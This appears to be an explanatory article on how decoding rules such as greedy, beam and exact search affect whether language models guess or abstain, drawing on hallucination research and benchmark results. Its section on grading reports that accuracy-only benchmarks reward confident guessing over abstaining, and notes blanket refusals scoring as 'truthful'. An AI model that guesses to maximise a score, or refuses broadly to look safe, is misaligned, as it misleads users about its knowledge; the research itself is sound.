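# How decoding affects whether a language model guesses: methods for reducing unsupported answers

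## How a model turns probabilities into text, and where guesses come from

A large language model is a program that reads a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to pick one word and add it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoding" for any method that turns a model's output distributions into an output sequence when the model is used, and distinguishes it from training and from the wording of the prompt.

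Decoding affects reliability because the model computes probabilities for every question, even when it never learned the answer. If a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, the model still assigns some probability to each date, and a decoding procedure that always picks something will output a date. Whether the user sees that date, "I don't know" or a search result depends partly on the model and partly on the decoding rule.

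### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Splitting words into pieces can cause errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. A model may process the name as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the name letter by letter and counted correctly.

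Take the question "What is the capital of France?" For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. With only four, and with made-up logits, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate first token | Logit | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
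|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 148.4 | 0.574 |
| The | 4 | 54.6 | 0.211 |
| It | 4 | 54.6 | 0.211 |
| Madrid | 0 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

The last column is the next-token distribution. Here the decoding rule comes in. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with "Paris". A rule that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities starts with "The" about one time in five. (Many systems first divide the logits by a number called the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution.)

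Suppose the draw gives "The". The model now computes a fresh distribution for the text so far, in which "capital" might have probability 0.95, and after that "of", "France", "is" and "Paris" might have 0.99 each. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_T \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

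The probability of "The capital of France is Paris" is 0.211 × 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.19. No single wording has a probability above 0.574, but if answers that begin with "It" also name Paris, nearly all the probability is on answers that name Paris. An early error affects every later factor in the product. In the rare case where the model draws "Madrid", it computes every later distribution for a text that already begins with the wrong city.

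### Hallucination, guess and abstention

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) starts from an older definition, which covers content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source the model was given. Under the older definition, an answer is checked against that source rather than against facts about the world.

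Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives an example in which faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy conflict. A passage names the previous holder of an office, and the user asks who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage is faithful to the source but false. Giving the new holder's name from memory may be true, but the passage does not support it. If the user instead asks who held the office according to the document, the copied name is the right answer. A decoding method can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other, so a reported drop in "hallucination" means little unless the reader knows which standard the experimenters applied.

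A guess is a specific answer for which the model's own probabilities offer little support. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, as day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but the real date is in autumn. Even if one of these answers had been right, it would still have been a guess. A false statement is not always a guess, because a model that has picked up a common misconception from its training text may repeat it every time with high probability. Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. They do not expect their detection method to work on errors that a model makes consistently. The same limit applies to any method that looks for uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

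Instead of guessing, a model can abstain, which means declining to give a specific answer. The response to a question with one right answer can therefore be correct, wrong, or an abstention, and a method can reduce wrong answers by turning them into either correct answers or abstentions.

### Why a spread-out distribution is ambiguous

The usual measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability is entropy:

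$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for four tokens it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when they are equally probable. The distribution in the table has an entropy of about 1.44 bits. This is fairly high because there are several good ways to begin the sentence, even though there is practically no uncertainty about the capital of France.

For the birthday question, the same model might give "March" a logit of 5, "June" and "January" 4 each, and "I", the start of "I don't know", 0. These logits produce the same four probabilities as before, and again an entropy of 1.44 bits, but this time the model lacks the fact. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what the tokens mean, so no entropy threshold at this step could let the first answer through and stop the second.

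Averaging over a whole answer does not remove the difficulty. The standard token-entropy score is the mean of the entropies at all positions, and Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this mean weights every position equally, even those with little bearing on the answer. Uncertainty between two acceptable phrasings therefore raises the score just as uncertainty between two dates would.

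Both causes appear in real output. Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction refineries and power plants belong to. The repeated answers differed in wording but agreed on the industrial sector, and an entropy computed over exact wordings wrongly marked them as confabulation. When asked about the function of the protein stard10, the model gave a different answer each time, naming the cytoskeleton, meiotic recombination and lipid metabolism, so the high entropy was a correct warning.

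Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, entropy over meanings, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer, separated wrong from right answers better than entropy over wordings did. It scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy over wordings is still useful, because missing knowledge does raise it.

Low token entropy can mislead too. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small model, Qwen 0.5B, on a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five repeated samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an entropy of 1.922 bits over the answers. A token entropy that low implies a probability above 0.999, and such a token would come back on practically every draw, so the two numbers can hardly describe the same distribution.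 Perhaps the repeated samples used different settings from the measured answer. If so, part of the model's apparent false certainty comes from the measurement settings.

### Calibration, and why pretraining leaves errors behind

Calibration is the match between confidence and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if about a share $q$ of the answers it gives probability $q$ are correct. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, it is perfectly calibrated, but any decoding rule that picks a date from that distribution will be wrong 364 times in 365.

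Kalai and colleagues base their account of hallucination on this gap. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train the model on a huge body of text to give high probability to the text that comes next. No one labels the statements true or false. The aim is a distribution $\hat p$ close to the distribution $p$ of the training text. Kalai and colleagues claim that achieving this aim produces errors of a predictable kind, even when every statement in the training text is true.

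The argument starts from a simpler task, which is to sort texts into valid and invalid ones. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible but wrong texts. Any language model can do the sorting: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and invalid otherwise. With $\mathcal{V}$ for the set of valid texts, the result is

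$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate as a sorter, and $\delta$ is the difference between the share of probability that the model and the training distribution place on texts above the threshold.

The inequality comes from the two ways sorting can go wrong. If an erroneous text lies above the threshold, the model gives it a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. If a valid text lies below the threshold, the model gives it a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. A calibrated model places about as much total probability on the texts below the threshold as the training distribution does. The valid ones can take up very little of that total, so the rest falls on errors. After pretraining, $\delta$ should be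 small, because otherwise scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the fit, and training tends to find such improvements.

What remains is to ask when sorting is hard. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model sorts misspellings out. Birthdays follow none. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays: no algorithm, however good, could learn to predict the label from the picture. For such arbitrary facts Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, tie the error rate to the singleton rate sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share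 of things seen only once so far. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 if all the questions ask for birthdays) and $\varepsilon_N$ is a correction that shrinks as the training data grow. The popular summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The correction terms matter more than that summary suggests. With 100 million training examples the bound comes to about 18%, less $\delta$. With a million it is about 8%, and with ten thousand it is below zero and excludes nothing. At the scale of a commercial model's training text the summary is fair enough.

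The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has one wording, and that the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The conclusion depends more heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that correct answers are random and independent of each other, so that no pattern connects them, which fits birthdays but not arithmetic. The second is that the model is roughly calibrated. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, because abstention counts as a valid response, but it would be a poor copy of its training text, and $\delta$ would be large.

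The theorem concerns models as pretraining leaves them, so it does not make hallucination inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues describe one that never hallucinates, which consists of a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached and otherwise responds "I don't know". Later training can move a model away from calibration. Calibration charts for OpenAI's GPT-4 show that it was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Losing calibration may not reduce guessing, because most tests give no credit for abstaining and full credit for a lucky guess.

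Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then fine-tuned four small transformer models (the architecture behind current language models) on synthetic biographies. In the smallest, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% but made calibration worse, a trade-off the theory predicts. But in both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced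 them, by 8 to 10%. All of this evidence comes from small models and artificial facts.

Giving up calibration may not be enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the 2024 theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala from which the argument developed. That version has no prompts, and it assumes that true statements are rare among all plausible ones and that every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. Its weaker form no longer guarantees hallucination once the training data grow large enough. Das and Srivastava show that, under the same assumptions, a model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone does not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

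The account doesn't explain why models often invent book and article references, even though most publications appear many times in the training text, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than a database would. If so, a model can lack a fact that appeared many times in its training text.

### What decoding can and cannot change

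A decoding rule can use the probabilities a model has computed to choose among candidates, combine several predictions into one, or withhold an answer. How much this helps depends on those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues report a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. When the model readily produces the right answer, as it did here, a better rule may select it more reliably. But if the model spreads its probability for a birthday evenly over 365 dates, any rule that names a date will be right one time in 365 on average. The only way to improve on this is to abstain, which prevents 364 wrong answers for each correct one it loses.

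Drawing many samples and comparing them does not get around this. The comparison can reveal that a model's answers disagree, but, as Huang points out, their agreement is not independent evidence, since all the samples come from the same model. New knowledge has to come from outside the model. If the system finds an obituary and places it in the prompt, the model computes its probabilities from text that includes the date, so the distribution changes before any decoding rule is applied.

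## How to tell whether a decoding method reduced guessing

Since a method can reduce wrong answers simply by making a model abstain more often, judging whether it did anything more useful takes two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and risk is the share of given answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers given}}{\text{questions asked}} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers given}}$$

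### Comparison at equal coverage

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 40%. If a rule then withholds half the answers at random, on average 30 correct and 20 wrong answers get through. The number of wrong answers falls from 40 to 20, but the risk is still 40%, so a user who receives an answer has no more reason to trust it than before. A useful rule withholds wrong answers more often than correct ones. If it also lets 50 answers through and 40 of them are correct, the risk is 20%.

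The two rules are easy to compare because both answer 50 questions. If the useful rule had answered only 10, its risk would have been hard to interpret, since almost any sensible rule has a low risk when it answers only the easiest questions. Methods must therefore be compared at equal coverage, including methods that pick a better answer rather than withhold a bad one. A decoding rule that raises the model's score from 60 to 70 out of 100 has a risk of 30%, which is higher than the useful rule's 20%, but it answers every question. A fair comparison would let the new rule withhold its 50 least certain answers too. Similarly, a model trained to abstain should be compared with a model that lacks this training but uses a confidence threshold that gives the same coverage.

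### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, instead of coverage and risk. An abstention on these tests scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Developers choose models and methods partly by such scores, so a method that withholds bad answers tends to look like it makes the model worse.

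Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds $t$. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) With $t = 0$, the rule is ordinary accuracy.

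Applied to the example above, the scores per 100 questions are:

| Policy | Coverage | Risk | Accuracy (no penalty) | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 40% | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Withhold half at random | 50% | 40% | 30 | 10 | −30 |
| Withhold half usefully | 50% | 20% | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The useful rule scores lower than answering everything on accuracy, but higher under either penalty. With a penalty of 3, however, even withholding answers at random raises the score, from −60 to −30, because the model's average answer loses points. A better penalized score therefore does not by itself show that a method distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

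Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of grading on four leading models of early 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. In all four models, the check lowered accuracy, by 3 to 13 percentage points, and raised the score that deducts one point per wrong answer. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the penalized score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question. Those figures imply that coverage fell from 93% to 56% and risk from about 47% to 25%. Random withholding would have left the risk at about 47%, so the check withheld wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

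The same authors compared two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy but made more than three times as many errors. The authors then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so the models should always give their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
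| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

The last two rows compare the models at nearly equal coverage, where GPT-5-mini can answer hardly more questions correctly than o4-mini. Its advantage comes from abstaining selectively. Compared with guessing, it gives up about 6 correct answers per 100 questions and avoids about 56 wrong ones. Coverage also varies between runs. In an earlier OpenAI run, the corresponding GPT-5 model abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions rather than 63%.

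Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. With penalties of 3 and 9 stated this way, all four leading models still scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered. Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that real users rarely state a scoring rule. A model might respond well to a stated penalty and still guess when a question doesn't include one.

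### What the main tests measure

Of the common tests, SimpleQA most closely matches the situation where a model lacks a fact. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) and required every question to have a single answer that does not change over time. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "correct given attempted" score equals 1 minus risk.

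The F-score, the usual single-number summary, still favors guessing. With $N$ questions, $a$ attempts and $c$ correct answers, it equals $2c/(N+a)$. One more attempt with probability $p$ of being right adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the F-score whenever $p$ is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by answering any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting right. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4 against 35.0) although it answered 61% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 36% for Claude. Wei and colleagues point out this problem and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

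SimpleQA scores also don't measure everyday error rates. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and about 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers. The scores don't measure how a model behaves when it writes several paragraphs, either.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which researchers use very often to test decoding methods, measures whether a model repeats misconceptions that lead some people to answer its 817 questions falsely. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A learned misconception like this isn't a guess in the sense used here, so a method can raise a model's TruthfulQA score by suppressing popular myths while the model still invents birthdays as often as before.

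When a model writes its own answers, the test scores truth and informativeness separately. The instructions for human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) illustrate the difference with the reply "I have no comment", which is truthful because it avoids false information but uninformative because it does not try to answer. A model that always gave this reply would get a perfect truth score. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, most of the gain in truth came from true but uninformative answers. The share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share of answers both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

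The multiple-choice version avoids this problem. The experimenters calculate the probability the model assigns to each of several prepared true and false answers, without having it write one. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability given to the prepared answers. This tests whether a method shifts probability toward the truth, but not whether the model would have produced any of the prepared answers or abstained.

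The versions can disagree completely about one method. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, propose END, which favors tokens whose probability rises sharply in the later layers of the network. On Qwen-2-7B, compared with greedy decoding, END changed the TruthfulQA results as follows:

| Measure | Greedy | END |
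|---|---|---|
| True answers | 73.6% | 70.8% |
| Combined truth and informativeness | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| Refusals | 34.2% | 8.6% |
| Multiple choice (MC1) | 42.8% | 42.8% |

END slightly lowered the truth score, greatly raised the combined score, and left the multiple-choice score unchanged. The first two results are consistent if nearly all refusals counted as true. In that case, coverage rose from 66% to 91% while risk fell from about 40% to 32%, which would be a real improvement. But the improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because fine-tuned language models did the grading, and Lin and colleagues had found that this kind of automatic grading is strongly biased toward calling longer answers informative. The gains are much smaller on tests with fixed answers. With Llama-2-7B, the combined score rose from 39% to 61%, but the multiple-choice score rose only from 33.5% to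 34.4%, and exact matches on TriviaQA only from 44.4% to 46.9%.

A decoding method can raise the share of supported statements in a long answer by making the answer shorter. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text such as a biography into short factual statements and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. If 30 of a biography's 40 statements are supported, it scores 75%. A decoding method that shortens it to 10 statements, 9 of them supported, raises the score to 90% but loses 21 supported statements. This is the same coverage problem that arises when a model answers fewer questions, so evaluations should report the number of supported statements along with the percentage.

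Splitting and checking the statements adds errors, and Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that these errors can seriously distort measurements of uncertainty. They instead generate tasks with one exact long answer, such as multiplying matrices, so a program can check every element without a judge. On these tasks, precision (the share of stated elements that are right) and recall (the share of required elements that appear) have a correlation of 0.98, so reporting one is enough. This probably does not hold for biographies, which have no fixed number of facts to include. Matrix multiplication also reveals little about missing facts.

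Other tests use questions about things that do not exist. TruthfulQA includes a few, such as how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire. GPT-3's answer was to invite the vampire home and stake them. The reference answer is that vampires are not real, which is more useful than "I don't know". If a test contains only questions about invented people, any specific detail in an answer is unsupported, and a model that refuses every question gets full marks. The test therefore also needs matching questions about real people, to show how many good answers the method suppresses. Lin and colleagues used similar matching for a different purpose. They changed one to three words in TruthfulQA questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, then checked whether the models still failed.

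### Controls for a fair comparison

The baseline should include greedy decoding. Random sampling sometimes draws a wrong token when the most probable one was right, so a new method can beat random sampling just by being less random. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main TruthfulQA results.

The competing methods should also use equal computation. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested needs two answers and a judgment, while the baseline needs one answer. A fair baseline would use the same three calls in some other way. Huang asks for an equal number of tokens or equal time, particularly when a method can revise an earlier choice, because ordinary decoding cannot. In image captioning, experimenters can also test whether a simpler change without the claimed mechanism gives the same gain.

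Experimenters should choose a method's settings on data separate from the test questions. If they try many settings on the test questions and report the best result, some of the gain is luck. Lin and colleagues rule out this problem for their own baselines, including the choice of prompt. Wu and colleagues use validation runs on each benchmark to set END's strength, which ranges from 1 to 3 for free generation and from 0.25 to 0.5 for multiple choice. A deployed system would need settings that work without information about which benchmark a question resembles.

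Finally, the test should use current models. The END experiments used Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2, and a method may fix a weakness that later training has already removed. Such findings can date quickly, as TruthfulQA's best-known result did. In 2021 the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful, but in several models released soon afterward, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, truthfulness on the multiple-choice test rose again with size among the largest versions.

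## Choosing the most probable words: greedy decoding and beam search

The simplest decoding rules choose high-probability text without randomness. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, beam search compares several partial texts, and exact search finds the most probable complete text. When a model lacks the answer, the three can produce different outputs, because the most probable first word may not begin the most probable answer.

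### How the three searches work

Greedy decoding never reconsiders a token once it has added it to the text. Beam search keeps $k$ partial texts at once, where $k$ is the beam width. At each step it extends each of them by every token in the vocabulary $V$ and keeps the $k$ most probable results:

$$B_t = \text{top}_k\,\{\, y \circ w \;:\; y \in B_{t-1},\; w \in V \,\}$$

$B_t$ is the set of texts kept after step $t$, and $y \circ w$ is the text $y$ with the token $w$ added. A finished text is carried forward unchanged and ranked against those still growing. With $k = 1$, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues note that beam search consistently finds more probable texts than greedy decoding but can still miss the most probable one. It may drop a text with an improbable start before scoring its later tokens.

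Exact search can find the most probable text without scoring every possible text, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. This works because adding a token can never raise a text's probability. Once the search has found a complete text with a probability of 30%, it can discard every partial text below 30%, along with all its continuations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this kind of search on machine translation, and later researchers extended it to language models with 7 billion parameters.

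### The birthday example

Suppose a user asks for an obscure person's birthday. The model gives a 70% probability to answers that begin "She was born on", split evenly among 365 dates, and 30% to "I don't know". For simplicity, treat each quoted phrase as one token.

Greedy decoding compares 70% with 30% and takes "She was born on". Every continuation is now a date, so it names one, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Exact search compares complete answers. Each full date has a probability of 0.70 × 1/365, or about 0.19%, so "I don't know" is more than 150 times as probable as any of them, and exact search returns it. (Lowering the temperature before random sampling would move the output toward greedy decoding's choice.)

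Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both openings after the first step and then also returns "I don't know". But this result depends on the wording. If the 70% were split equally between "She was born on" and "Her birthday is", the beam would keep those two at 35% each, drop "I don't know" at 30%, and end with a date.

### The most probable text may be empty

Exact search abstains in this example because "I don't know" has one wording, while the probability on dates is split among 365 texts. It can also abstain when the model puts most of its probability on the correct answer. If all 70% were on the correct date but divided equally among four phrasings, each would have 17.5%, and exact search would still return "I don't know".

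*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows how strong this effect can be even in a perfectly trained model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and some of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as the bad examples make up less than a third of the data. A scientific abstract might have $2^{100}$ equally good versions. If there are again 10 bad outputs, a bad output becomes the most probable once the bad examples exceed about 8 in $10^{30}$.

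They then ran exact search on 1,000 instructions. For the base version of LLaMA-7B, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. Most of the prompts for which base LLaMA's most probable response was not empty were factual requests with a single answer, where the probability is split among fewer good wordings. Translation models behave similarly. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation was the best-scoring output for more than half of their sentences.

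These empty outputs are poor evidence that a model lacks the answer, because the most probable single output can still be one the model almost never produces when sampled. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. For sentences with at least one empty sample, an average of only 1.2 of the 1,000 were empty.

Beam search often avoids the problem because it fails to find the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne found that it missed the best-scoring translation in most cases, even with a width of 100. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira (2020), in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, likewise observe that it usually produces coherent text from models whose most probable output is often empty. A common fix is to divide a text's log-probability by its length, but this can favor guesses. With this scoring, a four-token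 "I don't know" in the birthday example would beat an eight-token sentence with a date but lose to a 25-token sentence with the same date and predictable padding.

A related weakness of greedy decoding is that it compares tokens rather than answers. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model put a total probability of 0.501 on tokens that could begin one of the cathedral's names, mainly "Saint", "St" and "C". But the most probable of these had only 0.244, so greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had 0.312.

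In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers came with a probability of at least 0.2 on first tokens that fit the correct answer, and the share rose with model size. That range overstates how often the model had the answer, because in about four fifths of these cases the first token fit the correct answer and the error came later. When a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", for example, the probability of "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. In only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers did greedy decoding choose a first token that fit no correct name. In the larger models, this usually happened because a wrong token had high probability, rather than because the probability of the correct name was split among its spellings.

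### The first token usually decides between answering and abstaining

In the birthday example, the outcome depends on whether an answering or an abstaining token comes first. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models behave this way, using ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three question sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions concern unsolved problems or future events, ask about something the accompanying passage does not state, or need a document that the researchers removed.

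They divided the vocabulary into 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "I", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and all other tokens. The commit-abstain margin is the difference between the highest logit in each group, computed before the model writes anything:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{answer}}}{p_{\text{abstain}}}$$

If the best answering token has a probability of 70% and the best abstaining token 30%, the margin is 0.85. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its best answering token was about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining token.

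By definition, greedy decoding starts with an answering token whenever the margin is positive. The margin's sign also matched whether the full output answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began as answers but reversed partway. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

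Greedy decoding can start an answer even when abstention has more total probability, because the margin depends only on the most probable token in each group. If "She" has 35% and "I", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown" have 20% each, greedy decoding starts with "She", even though the three tokens that begin an abstention total 60%.

To find the source of the preference, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. The margin is therefore a sum of contributions, some toward answering and some toward abstaining. The researchers put an adjustable gate on every component and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure, first to open all the gates and then to close them. A median of 5.2% of components had gates that resisted this pressure. They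 call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open.

The commitment-promoting components tend to be in earlier layers. Contributions toward answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model went on to abstain. When the model correctly abstained, later components then sharply reduced the total. When it answered an unanswerable question, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the correction that followed was too weak to prevent an answer. Strengthening the abstention-promoting components up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%.

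Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly switched decisions from abstaining to answering, the opposite of what their name suggests. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Besides pushing the model toward answering, these components apparently carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the contributions of these components to decide when to abstain. It made the right decision in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% when using the sign of the margin. A similar network trained on randomly chosen other components reached only about 69%, so the choice of components matters.

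Most of the gain, however, comes from answering questions that the model had wrongly declined. Refusals of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the two kinds of question were equally common, which fits the baseline figures, the share of unanswerable questions that received an answer fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, so fewer wrong refusals account for roughly four fifths of the improvement. The network also used a tuned threshold, while the margin used a fixed threshold of zero. On a measure that does not depend on the threshold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.782 to 0.864. The gain in accuracy was smaller, 6.9 points, on two question sets that the network had not seen in training. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it provides little evidence about questions such as an obscure person's birthday, where an answer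 exists but the model lacks it.

A prompt can also commit a model to answering before it writes its first token. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete lists such as "the following 25 manga" by a fictitious artist, with the number 1 already written. Under greedy decoding, the Pythia models never abstained. The share of invented items rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the smaller models repeated themselves more often.

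### How an early error shapes later text

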